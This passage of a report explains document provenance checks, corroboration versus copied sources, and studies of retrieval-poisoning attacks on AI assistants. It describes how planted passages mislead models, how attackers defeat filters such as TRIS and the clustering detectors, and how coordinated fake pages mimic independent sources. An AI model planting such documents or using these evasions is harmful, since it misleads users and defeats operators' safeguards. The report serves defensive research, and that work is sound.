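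| Still current | The author's latest version, a retraction notice | Errors that nobody has corrected yet |
| True | Evidence from outside the document | Depends on how good that evidence is |

A digital fingerprint, or hash, is a short string that software calculates from a file. A common method, SHA-256, always produces 256 bits, whatever the file's size. Changing a single digit in the file produces a different hash, and nobody has published a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If the firm recorded the notice's hash when it received the notice, it can recalculate the hash each time the assistant retrieves the file. If someone has since changed the 18 to 28, the two hashes won't match.

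This only works if the firm recorded the hash before the tampering and kept it where the employee couldn't replace it. If the system calculates the hash afterwards, the altered document will pass the check. Hashes are also too sensitive for most web pages, because a new menu or advertisement changes the hash just as a new weight limit does. A mismatch doesn't mean that the text is false, since a contractor's unauthorised but accurate correction would cause one too.

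A digital signature can identify the author of a document, which a hash can't do. The council keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public one. Its software combines the secret key with the notice's hash to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the notice. The employee can't sign the altered notice as the council, because he doesn't have the secret key. The haulier's firm still needs to know that the public key belongs to the council and that nobody has stolen the secret one. The padlock in a web browser is weaker evidence. It shows that the page came from the council's site over a secure connection, but it would also appear if an intruder had edited the page on the council's server.

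An archived copy needs no preparation by the author. If the Wayback Machine stored the notice in March with a limit of 18 tonnes, the firm's copy with a limit of 28 looks suspicious. But the comparison doesn't show who made the change, and the council may have raised the limit itself after strengthening the bridge in April. An edit history, like the one Wikipedia keeps for each article, can list each change with its date and the account that made it. It won't help if the attacker bypassed the editing system and changed the stored file.

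None of these checks would catch the clerk's typing error of 18 tonnes instead of 13. If the council signed and released that notice, the hash and archived copy match, the signature is valid, and there is no correction. The checks would not catch a dishonest author either. If Russia's defence ministry had signed its announcement about Volnoye, the signature would have proved that the announcement came from the ministry, which nobody doubted. Research on filtering tends to leave this problem aside. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) explicitly excludes the truth of "a fluent falsehood with legitimate provenance" from its threat model.

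### Documents that go out of date

Documents can also become wrong without an attacker. Suppose the council inspects the bridge and lowers the limit from 18 tonnes to 13. The firm's stored notice still has a matching hash and a valid signature because nobody has changed it. If the council once issued a signed notice with a 28-tonne limit, an attacker can exploit this by putting that old notice back in the collection. It will pass every check except the one for a newer version.

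The reverse happens when a live page changes after an assistant has cited it. The haulier gets an answer of 18 tonnes on Monday, the council edits its page on Tuesday, and on Wednesday the link opens a page that gives 13. The citation now looks like an error, though the page supported the claim when the assistant made it. An audit that downloads the page after the edit will wrongly count the citation as an error. A dated copy of the page, stored with the answer, would show the text the assistant had, but the haulier would still need the live page to find out which limit applies today.

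Scientific journals signal this kind of change more formally. When a journal retracts a paper, it publishes a notice and marks the paper on its website, but copies elsewhere stay as they were. A copy of the Cureus paper that cited the bixonimania hoax, downloaded before the retraction, would still match its old hash and still support a claim that the disease exists. Even a marked copy can mislead an assistant if the word "retracted" is in the title and the model receives only a paragraph from page 4. Checking each cited paper against a list of retractions would catch both problems. It would miss an unretracted review that repeats the paper's claim, or a bad paper that the journal hasn't yet examined.

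### False documents in a collection

Most documents in an assistant's collection have no signature, and often nobody has recorded a hash, so the operator may try to spot false documents by their text. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) gives an example where this fails, involving an assistant that stores records of earlier conversations. A user has 20 Spotify playlists, and an attacker adds a record, in ordinary conversational language, that gives the number as 15. A scanner that looks for suspicious wording finds none, because "falsity is not a property of text". The same applies to the bridge notice, where 28 is as ordinary a number as 18.

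Researchers have mostly tested attackers who can add documents to a collection but can't change existing ones. The best-known experiment is *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024). The attacker picks a question and a false answer, for example that Tim Cook is the chief executive of OpenAI, and adds five documents written to make the assistant give that answer. The attacker can't read the collection or query the model. The attack succeeded about 90% of the time. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, it succeeded 97% of the time, with five false documents per question among nearly 2.7 million genuine ones.

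A large collection offers less protection than one might expect, because the model receives only the few passages that search ranks highest. Later studies repeated this attack, or close versions of it, on Natural Questions with different numbers of passages.

| Test | False documents per question | Passages given to the model | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | 5 | 5 | 97% |
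| Dahal and Xiong | 5 | 5 | 92% |
| Dahal and Xiong | 1 | 5 | 64% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2 | 10 | 32% |
| Bin Munir and colleagues | 5 | 50 | 67% |

An attacker doesn't need to fill all five places in the model's input with false documents, though doing so would keep the model from receiving the truth. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) took the 92 attacks that had succeeded with five false documents and gave the model one false passage at a time. In 91 of them, a single passage was enough. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used only one false document per question and succeeded in 61% to 91% of cases, depending on the model and the questions. However, its collections had as few as 115 genuine passages, so the false document had little competition.

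Some of these rates are too high because many studies count an attack as successful if the false answer appears anywhere in the model's output, even in a sentence that rejects it. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from more than one document, Dahal and Xiong found the attacker's answer in 17 of 100 outputs before they added any false passages to the collection. With one false passage, the count rose to 60. An AI judge that checked whether the output endorsed the false answer counted only 35, with 9 more uncertain. The models in these experiments are also small or several generations old, so the rates may not hold for current assistants. On the other hand, the attackers had to compete with genuine documents, while the employee who edits the notice replaces the correct figure with the wrong one.

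### What the defences catch, and what they cost

*TRIS*, a defence built by Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), filters the retrieved passages before the assistant answers. It groups them by meaning, keeps the largest group, and then drops passages with signs of known attacks. In an optional further step, a language model compares each passage with what it learned in training and rejects clear contradictions. The researchers compared the basic version with two earlier defences. RobustRAG examines passages separately and combines the results, while TrustRAG ranks them by a trust score. Each table cell gives the share of questions that received the attacker's answer, followed by the share that received the correct one.

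| Defence | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO (Bing searches) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% / 33% | 87% / 13% | 64% / 32% |
| RobustRAG | 2% / 63% | 1% / 5% | 5% / 76% |
| TrustRAG | 2% / 74% | 11% / 57% | 20% / 60% |
| TRIS | 3% / 74% | 14% / 58% | 4% / 76% |
| No attack, no defence | – / 76% | – / 74% | – / 82% |

TRIS stopped most of the attacks. Its share of correct answers came within 2 points of the unattacked level on Natural Questions and within 6 on MS MARCO, but stayed 16 points below it on HotpotQA. The researchers attribute the HotpotQA gap to the filter discarding passages that the questions needed. RobustRAG's score of 5% on HotpotQA probably understates its performance. In a rerun with 30 questions, the same setting gave 53% correct answers, which Bin Munir and colleagues couldn't reconcile with the earlier figure, and a better setting gave 67%.

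Keeping the largest group of passages relies on the genuine ones being in the majority. That was true when five of 50 passages were false. When the system retrieved only five passages in total, attacks got past TRIS 85% to 93% of the time. The whole collection might contain only two genuine pages about the haulier's bridge. Five planted pages would then form the largest group, and the filter could throw out the council's notice.

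TRIS also did worse against attackers who knew how it worked. On Natural Questions, they succeeded 32% of the time against the basic version. Turning on the comparison with the model's knowledge cut this to 15% but added 16 to 19 seconds per question. That comparison can't help with facts the model never learned. For ten questions about events after the model's training, it made no judgement and let every document through. It would probably also let through a document about a new weight limit on a small bridge.

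Other detectors fail more abruptly. Dahal and Xiong tested two that measure how closely each retrieved passage matches the question and withhold the answer if the pattern looks odd. Both were set to raise a false alarm on about 1% of clean questions. On HotpotQA, each detector caught 59 of 60 attacks that used one false passage, but none of the 96 that used five. Presumably one false passage stands out from the genuine ones retrieved with it, while five similar ones leave no genuine passages for comparison.

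A defence can even make an attack more effective. The simplest one Dahal and Xiong tried was an instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence. With one false passage, the share of answers that endorsed the attacker's claim rose from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 55% on Natural Questions. Their adapted version of TrustRAG cut endorsement on HotpotQA from 35% to 11%, but they couldn't establish how much it harmed answers when there was no attack. When they ran it on 200 ordinary questions without an attack, the AI judge could not determine whether 147 of the answers were correct.

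Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 evaluations of defences and found that 12 didn't report how often the defence wrongly flags genuine documents at the setting it uses. That rate matters a great deal when false documents are rare. If one retrieved passage in 1,000 is false and a filter wrongly flags 5% of the genuine ones, it will discard about 50 genuine passages for every false one it could catch.

### Conclusions that no single document contains

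Filters that examine documents one at a time can also miss a misleading conclusion that depends on several documents together. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of posts about delayed flights, crowded terminals and stranded passengers. A reader might conclude that the airport has closed, though none of the posts establishes it. A filter has nothing to remove, because every post can be true.

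Hu and colleagues tested 14 models with 1,090 rumours from real events on Twitter. For each rumour, they arranged material from true reports so that it suggested the rumour without stating it. During the 2014 siege of a café in Sydney, for instance, a count of 13 people appeared near reports about hostages, and a model concluded that there were 13 hostages. Twelve of the 14 models accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time. When five copies of a model voted, the majority still accepted 60% to 75% of the rumours, since all five had read the same posts.

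Suppose the haulier's assistant finds three accurate pages, which report that the council has finished repairs, that workers have taken down the diversion signs, and that the bus company is running double-deckers over the bridge again. The assistant concludes that the bridge is open to all lorries and cites all three. Each page supports its own statement, but even together they don't support that conclusion. A strict judge of support should therefore reject it, but a reader who opens one link and finds a genuine page that is clearly about the reopening may accept it.

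Hu and colleagues built a monitor that warns the model when a set of posts promotes a claim that no single post directly supports. With the warning and the option of answering "uncertain", four models made the right decision 5.6 to 29 percentage points more often. The gain is smaller than it looks because two thirds of the test claims were rumours, so a model that always answered "uncertain" would have scored 66%. The four models scored only 68% to 77% on the version of the test with fictional names, where they did best. The monitor also found direct support for only 39% of the true claims. It checks each post separately, so it can't recognise a conclusion that properly follows from two posts together.

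Support checks are less useful when the documents imply the false conclusion. In *InceptionRAG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split a false answer between two planted passages, neither of which states it. Anyone who accepts both passages must accept the answer, so an assistant that cites both should get full marks for citation recall. When the pair was among ten retrieved passages, it misled Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in 83% to 90% of cases. The attack still succeeded in 15% to 79% of cases when five existing filters were tested one at a time.

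Larger models tended to be easier to mislead this way, perhaps because they are better at combining facts. Dahal and Xiong found a much weaker effect when a planted passage had to combine with a genuine one. Only 7 of 311 attempts on a small Llama model clearly depended on both passages, and none did on a larger one. Zhang and colleagues controlled both passages and tuned them against the model, which probably explains much of the difference.

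Having the model read each document separately and then take a vote breaks the connection between the passages. Zhang and colleagues found that this made the attack less successful, but it also made the assistant noticeably worse at ordinary questions that need several documents. A filter can instead examine the retrieved documents as a group. *GuardRAG* (2026) tested three of the more direct attacks and found that in 862 of 900 cases, all the planted documents for a question fell into a single cluster of similar texts. Genuine documents can cluster too, for example when four local papers reprint the council's notice, so a cluster justifies a closer look but doesn't prove an attack.

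In *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and Praça (2026) spread a misleading claim over five plausible documents and tested 108 combinations of collections, search methods and models. A system designed to spot planted material scored most of the text in those documents as normal. Giving the model five passages instead of two raised the attack's success rate by about 8 percentage points on average, because more of the planted documents reached the model together. Adding a second, clean copy of the same collection lowered the rate by about 8 points, although the copy contained no new information. This benefit disappeared when the attacker had planted documents in both copies.

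## How does independent corroboration differ from checking a citation?

A haulier who opens the council's notice and finds an 18-tonne limit has confirmed that the notice gives that limit. He still doesn't know whether the bridge can carry 18 tonnes, since the clerk may have mistyped the figure. To find out about the bridge itself, he needs evidence that didn't come from the notice.

Checking a citation establishes what a report says, while corroboration raises the probability that what it says is true. Corroboration is agreement between reports with different evidence roots, which are the original observations, measurements or interviews their information comes from. If the haulier checked 20 citations and they all led to pages that had copied the notice, he would gain no corroboration. He could gain some by phoning a second engineer who had inspected the bridge, even without a citation.

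### How much another report adds

Suppose the council has closed the bridge for repairs, and the haulier thinks there is a 10% chance that it reopened this morning. He then finds a report that it did. How much he should believe it depends on how likely such a report was in either case. Say the probability of the report is 0.8 if the bridge has reopened and 0.2 if it hasn't, so the report is four times as likely if the claim is true. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, is simplest in terms of odds:

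$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{report} \mid \text{claim true})}{P(\text{report} \mid \text{claim false})}$$

A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by four gives 4 to 9, or 4 chances in 13, which is 31%. The claim is now three times as probable, but still more likely false than true.

If three sites report the reopening independently, the haulier multiplies the odds by four for each report. The odds become 64 to 9, and the probability rises to 88%. But suppose the second and third sites automatically republish everything on the first. Once the first report is up, the copies will appear whether or not the bridge has reopened. Each copy therefore multiplies the odds by one, and the probability stays at 31%.

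A report from an attacker who would publish it whether or not the bridge had reopened also leaves the probability at 10%, because the report is equally likely either way. Usually the haulier can't be sure that a page is planted. If he thinks there is an even chance that it is, the report has a probability of 0.9 if the claim is true (halfway between 1 and 0.8) and 0.6 if it is false (halfway between 1 and 0.2). The ratio is 1.5, which raises the probability to only 14%.

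"Independent" has a narrower meaning here than in everyday speech. Two reliable sites will often agree because both are following the same events. In this example, the chance that a given site reports the reopening is 26% before the haulier has seen any other report, and 38% after he has seen one. The increase doesn't mean that anybody copied. Barnett's definition of complete independence, in *Belief Dependence*, allows for this kind of agreement. Two people's opinions are independent if one doesn't help to predict the other once we know whether the claim is true.

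Many real sources are only partly independent. Suppose the second site copies the first half of the time and does its own reporting otherwise, and the haulier can't tell which it did today. Once the first site has reported the claim, the second will report it too with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.6 if it is false. The second report then raises the probability that the claim is true from 31% to 40%, whereas a fully independent report would have raised it to 64%.

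| What the haulier has found | Probability that the bridge has reopened |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% |
| One report that an attacker would publish in any case | 10% |
| One report with an even chance of being planted | 14% |
| One ordinary report | 31% |
| One ordinary report and two copies of it | 31% |
| One ordinary report and two from sites that copy it half the time | 50% |
| Three independent reports | 88% |

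Finding the right row is hard in practice because different kinds of dependence can look alike. *The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) gives the example of two doctors who make the same diagnosis. They might have looked at the same test results, talked to each other or had the same training. Any of these could explain why they agree, and the agreement alone doesn't show which one does. In experiments the paper reviews, people tend to miss the redundancy when sources share evidence, and seem to do better when sources share a background.

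### Tracing a report to its root

Suppose four newspapers report that a factory fire injured 12 people, and all of them took the story from a news agency whose reporter had interviewed one fire officer. The four reports share one original source, the interview. If a fifth paper sends someone to the hospital to count the injured and takes the rest from the agency, it adds a second original source for the number of injured, but not for the cause of the fire. Readers therefore have to count original sources separately for each claim, because an article can be independent on one point and a copy on another.

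Medical research has a less obvious version of this problem, in which every document is original work. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of erenumab, a drug for preventing migraine. The STRIVE trial produced a main report and a later analysis, and a different trial, ARISE, produced its own report. A reader who finds all three papers has found two studies, because both STRIVE papers rest on the same patients. The later STRIVE paper may still be worth reading for its extra detail. Krishna and colleagues note that, according to the Cochrane Handbook, a guide for people who review medical evidence, reviewers should link all the reports of one study and keep the useful information from each.

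Independent evidence corroborates a claim only if it addresses that same claim and agrees with it. One claim in the paper is about olaparib, a cancer drug, as maintenance treatment after a first round of chemotherapy. An independent study that found a good result in relapsed patients doesn't corroborate that claim, because it tested the drug at a different stage of treatment. Another claim is that vitamin D reduces falls among older people. An independent trial of a large annual dose found more falls, which counts against the claim.

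Suppose the bus company's website, the local newspaper and a drivers' forum all give the bridge's limit as 18 tonnes because they took it from the notice. The engineer's report would expose the clerk's copying error, even though the report and the notice are both based on the same inspection. It wouldn't expose a mistake the engineer made during that inspection, which would take a second inspection to catch.

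Three pages that all give 18 are still decent evidence that the notice gave 18 when their writers copied it, which is useful to someone who suspects that the notice has been altered. Ludwig Wittgenstein made fun of expecting more than this from copies in *Philosophical Investigations*, where he imagines a man who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true. A second copy could reveal a smudged digit in the first, but it wouldn't help him find out whether the story is true.

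Writing about memory, Wittgenstein describes someone who isn't sure when a train leaves and might try to check by picturing the timetable, but the picture comes from the same memory that he doubts. *Hauptli’s Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein’s Philosophical Investigations* says that justification "consists in appealing to something independent".

AI assistants often cite several pages that repeat the same source. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, examined 256 answers from Yuanbao, a search assistant made by the Chinese company Tencent. All the answers had passed an automated check for correctness. In 85 of them (33%), the assistant cited several web addresses that traced back to too few independent sources. Another 27 had failed an earlier test, mostly because they lacked a valid citation,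 and were not tested for independence. Among the 229 answers that were, the share with too few independent sources was 37%.

These figures cover one service and only questions with a definite answer that software can check. They don't mean that the answers were wrong, and some questions may not have a second independent source. But a user who saw three links under one of these answers would probably have thought it better supported than it was. Tests of citation support would not have revealed this, since each of the three pages can support the claim even if they all rely on the same source.

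### When a claim comes back as its own confirmation

Copying can lead to circular citation, in which a claim returns to its origin as apparent confirmation. Suppose the local newspaper prints the clerk's figure of 18 tonnes, and an online guide to lorry routes copies it from the newspaper. A year later, the clerk is preparing a list of every weight limit in the district, doubts this one and searches the web. The newspaper and the guide both give 18 tonnes, so the clerk considers the figure confirmed and publishes the list.

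An assistant could now cite the notice, the newspaper, the guide and the list to the haulier. All four pages exist and support the claim, and the list looks like a fresh check by the council. But nobody has opened the engineer's report since the first notice went up. The clerk would have found 18 on the web whether or not it was right, so the list adds no evidence beyond the notice.

Following the links may not expose the problem. The list cites the guide, the guide cites the newspaper, and the newspaper cites the council, where a reader might reasonably stop. Dates can help, because a page can't be the source for one published earlier. They help less if the clerk later updates the original notice with a link to the list. Then every page cites another page, and none of the links leads to an inspection.

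The Cureus paper cited the hoax preprints about bixonimania, the invented disease, as genuine research. Using that paper to defend the preprints would have been circular, because it relied on them. An assistant's answer can also lead to circular citation. If a journalist takes a figure from the answer, the assistant may later find the journalist's article and cite it for the same figure.

There is no simple formula for discounting a claim that sources have repeated to one another. The usual tool for combining dependent evidence is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show what influences what and never form a loop. Pilditch and colleagues argue that in their present form these networks can't handle sources that all communicate with one another, even in principle. The practical remedy is to keep asking who observed or measured the thing, and to treat all the sources as one report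 until someone can say.

### Do followers add anything?

The discussion so far has assumed that copies add no evidence. Philosophers disagree about whether that is always right. The dispute began with *Experts* (Goldman 2001), which asks how a layperson should choose between experts who disagree, including whether to side with the majority. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. If the guru accepts a claim, a thousand followers will too, so a layperson who knows this should be no more convinced by 1,001 believers than by one.

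Goldman proves this with the same kind of ratio as in the bridge example. Let $X$ mean that the guru believes the claim, $Y$ that a follower believes it, and $H$ that it is true. Then

$$\frac{P(X \text{ and } Y \mid H)}{P(X \text{ and } Y \mid \text{not } H)} = \frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}$$

A blind follower is certain to agree with the guru whether the claim is true or false, so the last fraction is 1/1 and drops out. If a follower agrees with the guru only 40% of the time, but does so equally often for true and false claims, the fraction is 0.4/0.4 and his agreement also adds no evidence. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

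A second person who believes a claim adds evidence only if he is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. The second person may have separate access to the facts, as another eyewitness would. Or he may hear the first person's reasons, look for objections that the first person missed, and agree only after answering them.

Barnett gives an example of the second kind. Chad copies Beth's answer in a logic exam, but if it is wrong, he has a 50% chance of correcting it. Suppose Beth is right five times in six. If Chad ends up with the same answer, the probability that it is right rises from 83% to 91%. If he had worked it out separately and were as reliable as she is, it would rise to 96%.

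David Coady objected in *When experts disagree* (2006) that dependent opinions can add evidence even when the followers know nothing about the subject. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, illustrate this with a weather forecast for Porto Alegre, Brazil. People who trust a forecaster may be bad at predicting the weather but good at judging forecasters. When sensible people who know his record rely on him, that gives others a reason to rely on him too.

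Jennifer Lackey made a related point in 2013, which Barnett sets out at length. She distinguishes people who merely repeat a source from people who assess its reliability, watch for reasons to doubt it, and compare its claims with what they already believe. Lackey calls the second kind of reliance autonomous and argues that an opinion formed this way can add support even if it depends entirely on the source.

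Some invented numbers show how this can work. Suppose a forecaster is equally likely to be good, and right 90% of the time, or a guesser, and right 50% of the time. His forecast then has a 70% chance of being right. Suppose also that a woman who never looks at the sky but knows something about forecasters has a 90% chance of following a good one and a 30% chance of following a guesser. If she follows him, the chance that he is good rises from 50% to 75%, and the chance that his forecast is right rises from 70% to 80%.

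Coady is therefore right that a follower can add evidence without having any of her own about the weather. But the example also satisfies Goldman's condition. Good forecasters make more of the correct forecasts, so she follows 69% of the forecasts that turn out right and only 40% of those that turn out wrong, which means she isn't a non-discriminating reflector. Goldman's formula still holds, but Coady and Lackey show that more people meet its condition than the story of the guru suggests.

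A second follower with the same judgement as her, who makes up his own mind about the forecaster, raises the probability to 86%. No number of such followers can raise it above 90%, because they can at most establish that the forecaster is good, and good forecasters are wrong 10% of the time. A second good forecaster with his own data could raise it well past 90%.

Barnett adds that the useful evidence is the follower's assessment of the source. Suppose we already know that Chad looked into Beth's record and trusts her. His trust counts in favour of her answer even if he misses the exam, and we learn nothing more if he copies it.

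Coady also defends rumours, on the grounds that people tend to pass on the ones they find plausible, so a rumour that has spread widely has passed many small checks. In a review of Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, Alexandra (2014) replies that a false story can seem plausible to people who share the same false beliefs, and cites the blood libel against Jews in medieval Europe. Workplace rumours do tend to be accurate, but people at work often know something about the matter, care whether it is true and remember who was wrong last time. Few of these conditions hold when strangers copy a claim from one website to another.

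### An assistant as a follower

An assistant that picks its sources is also a kind of follower. Suppose the haulier has already read the notice, asks an assistant about the bridge, and gets 18 tonnes with a link to the same notice. Goldman's test is whether the assistant would have been less likely to repeat the figure if it were wrong. The clerk's error would almost certainly not have made the assistant less likely to repeat it, because an assistant would choose the notice for being on the council's website and looking official, whichever number the clerk had typed.

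Coady and Lackey's reply is stronger when the page is doubtful. Suppose an assistant repeats a site's report of the reopening 90% of the time when the report is true and 60% of the time when it is false, because the assistant passes over some of the unreliable sites. Its agreement would raise the probability that the report is true from 31% to 40%, as much as agreement from a site that copies half the time. But the haulier doesn't know the real percentages. Several assistants repeated Thomas Germain's story about hot dogs within a day, so they can't have vetted his site very strictly. An assistant may also cite a page only because its search returned nothing else.

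An assistant that compares several pages doesn't add independent evidence either. In another of Barnett's examples, Dawn asks three friends for their answers to a logic problem and adopts the most popular one. She may well be more reliable than any of them, but someone who already has the three answers learns nothing from hers. An assistant that summarises five pages does much the same. Its answer can be very useful to a reader who hasn't opened them. A reader who has should count the pages as evidence, but not the assistant's answer or that of a second assistant that found the same five pages.

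### The limits of corroboration

People who have never met can still make the same mistake. Barnett imagines millions of people who judge the sex of a chicken by the way it struts, a method that is right 90% of the time. Each may have discovered the method alone, but if nobody ever misapplies it, they will all give the same verdict on a given chicken, and the probability that they are right is 90% however many of them there are. Similarly, two engineers might separately work out the bridge's limit from an old drawing that shows the girders as thicker than they are. Their agreement would reassure the haulier, but measuring a girder would show that both had set the limit too high.

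Repeating the same method is sometimes a better check than using a different one. If the engineers don't know whether a gauge works at all, a second reading from it can be worth more than a reading from another gauge, as Pilditch and colleagues explain. Matching readings suggest that the gauge isn't producing random numbers, which makes both readings more credible. Once the engineers trust the gauge, they will usually learn more from a different instrument.

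Sources that look separate can also be coordinated. An attacker who knows that the haulier looks for three sources can publish three pages in different styles on different sites, much as the Pravda network spreads its stories over many web addresses. If he would publish all three whether or not the claim was true, finding them leaves the probability at 10%. Honest copying often leaves traces, such as an agency's name or an identical paragraph, but an attacker who wants the pages to look independent has reason to remove them.

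Other claims are true but have only one possible witness. Suppose an inspector writes that her manager told her, in private, to sign off a bridge she hadn't examined. Unless the manager confesses, nobody else can confirm it. The lack of a second report is very weak evidence against her, because there probably wouldn't be one even if she were telling the truth. If assistants repeated only corroborated claims, they would leave out her account along with the rumours.

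A reader can still look for evidence about the witness. Goldman suggests asking whether an eyewitness was at the scene and how good his eyesight is. He imagines sitting in a parked car with closed eyes while someone nearby describes the make and colour of each passing vehicle. You could reasonably believe the descriptions until you opened your eyes and saw that the speaker was wearing a blindfold. In the inspector's case, a reader could find out whether she worked for that manager and was on duty that day. Confirming these facts would not prove her story, but finding that one was false could discredit it.

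For some claims, the cited document is better evidence than any number of reports about it. If the haulier wants to know what a law says, he should read the official text. Newspaper articles about the law, however many there are, are wrong wherever they differ from that text. The same is true of a contract's terms or the wording of a press release. He doesn't need a second, independent source for the law's wording, but he still has to check that the text is genuine and in force, and a court may have interpreted it in a way he wouldn't expect.

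The same document can be conclusive for one claim and weak evidence for another. Suppose a clerk typed 18 instead of 13 in the signed order that sets a bridge's legal weight limit in tonnes. Until the council corrects the order, the legal limit is 18 tonnes, and a citation to the order is enough to verify it. But the order is weak evidence that the bridge will hold a 16-tonne lorry. That depends on the bridge's steel and concrete, so the haulier needs to check with the engineer.

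## Can AI systems tell independent sources from copies?

An assistant that finds four pages about the haulier's bridge has to work out whether they are four pieces of evidence or one. This comes up often because news outlets copy much of what they publish. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) ran a copy detector over 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9% of them.

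The detector splits the first 2,000 characters of each article into overlapping runs of five words. It links two articles if the runs they share make up at least about 60% of all the runs that appear in either article. The true share of copies is probably higher than 18.9%, because the sample held only about 28% of the full collection and so left out the matching articles for many copies. The detector also misses reworded stories. But 27 of 150 pairs that the researchers labelled were false matches, all caused by standard text such as login pages. Removing that text still left the overall figure at 18.9%.

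Of the 123 genuine copies among those pairs, 52 were news agency stories and 40 were articles that newspapers with the same owner shared. Most of the rest were syndicated or based on the same press release. Readers may recognise an agency story from its credit line, but few will know which local papers belong to the same company.

### How models count copies

Metales and colleagues then tested whether four models treat copies as confirmation. They wrote 80 false claims about invented people, such as a birthplace for "Ta Tasken", so the models couldn't know the answers from training. Each model received one or more reports of a claim, attributed to invented news outlets, and had to judge it true or false. The table gives the share of false claims that each model accepted.

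| Model | One report | Three copies, three outlets | Three copies, one outlet | Three copies, with a note that they share one source | Three reports in different words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 6% | 71% | 0% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 (14 billion) | 21% | 90% | 62% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 61% | 0% | 100% |

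The two small models clearly treated copies as extra evidence. Adding two reprints changed Llama 3.2's answer from false to true for 52 of the 80 claims, and never from true to false. Much of this effect came from the outlets' names, because Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from the same outlet. Acceptance didn't rise steadily with the number of copies, though. With ten copies, it fell back to 44% for Llama 3.2 and 50% for phi4, and the length of the prompt doesn't explain phi4's drop.

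Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93% of the claims on a single report, so copies could raise the rate only slightly. This high rate isn't obviously a mistake, though Metales and colleagues count it as a weakness. The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, since they had little but the reports to go on. If most news reports are true, "true" is a sensible answer for a model that isn't allowed to answer "unsure". Changing the answer because two more outlets have printed the same text is harder to defend.

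### When a model over-corrects

A note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story had little effect on Llama 3.2 and phi4, but it made Gemini 2.5 Pro reject far too many claims. Gemini accepted 64% of the claims when given one report, 76% when given three copies, and none once the note was added.

In the earlier example, one report that the bridge had reopened raised the probability to 31%, and two copies of that report did not change it. A haulier who had mistaken the copies for separate reports should go back to 31% when he learns they are copies, not to the 10% he started with or lower. By the same reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro should have gone back to accepting about 64% of the claims. Instead, it answered "false" for 90% of them and gave no verdict on the rest. It also rejected every true claim about an invented person, so it was treating the copying as evidence against the claim.

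Part of this drop comes from the forced choice between true and false. When the researchers allowed "unsure" as an answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted only 11% of the claims when given one report and answered "unsure" for the rest. With the note, it answered "unsure" for all of them. An assistant that can express doubt would therefore over-correct much less. The experiment didn't test one report on its own labelled as a wire story, which would have shown whether the model was reacting to the number of sources or just to the label.

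Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every claim backed by three differently worded reports, but its acceptance fell to 36% when a note described the reports as rewrites of one story. The model had no way to check whether the note was true, so someone could discredit a true story by passing off independent reports as copies. A false note that copies were independent made no significant difference to any of the four models.

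Unverified labels can make a claim more persuasive in other settings. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, ran more than ten million trials on twelve open models with up to 70 billion parameters. Nine of the models did arithmetic problems in which a user proposed a wrong answer. All nine adopted the wrong answer more often when the user wrote "my calculator showed it" than when the user wrote "I believe the answer is". The median difference was about 18 percentage points, even though a user can write the first phrase without having used a calculator.

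### Recognising shared evidence without using it

A model can also correctly identify that two documents share their evidence and still count them twice. Krishna and colleagues tested this with papers on trials of the migraine drug erenumab. They gave GPT-5.5 the main report of the STRIVE trial and asked whether a later STRIVE paper or the report of the ARISE trial came from an independent study. It correctly chose the ARISE report in all ten attempts. In separate conversations, they gave it both STRIVE papers and asked it to judge the evidence as a whole. It marked the later paper as independent corroboration in all five attempts.

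The same thing happened in two other cases, an asthma drug and a group of drugs for kidney disease. Three cases are a small sample, and repeating the same question only shows that the answers are consistent. In 45 control runs that repeated a passage or added nothing, GPT-5.5 never treated the evidence as having grown, so it wasn't counting every passage it received. It made the mistake when the second paper had new text and new analyses but the same patients.

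The most likely explanation is that only the first question prompts the model to look for shared origins. Unfortunately, the second is much closer to a doctor asking an assistant whether a drug works. In two further cases, Krishna and colleagues labelled each paper with its trial and told the model to combine evidence by trial. GPT-5.5's errors fell from four in five attempts to none in each case, and it still gave credit to independent trials. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B, kept making the mistake every time.

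*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) reports a similar gap in 500 scenarios with conflicting sources. A model's ability to identify a cue, such as where a report came from, didn't determine whether the cue influenced its judgment. Adding a written principle for weighing the evidence made two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models more sensitive to a source's reliability, by 39 and 47 percentage points, but a 9-billion-parameter version showed no comparable change.

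### Double counting in models from late 2026

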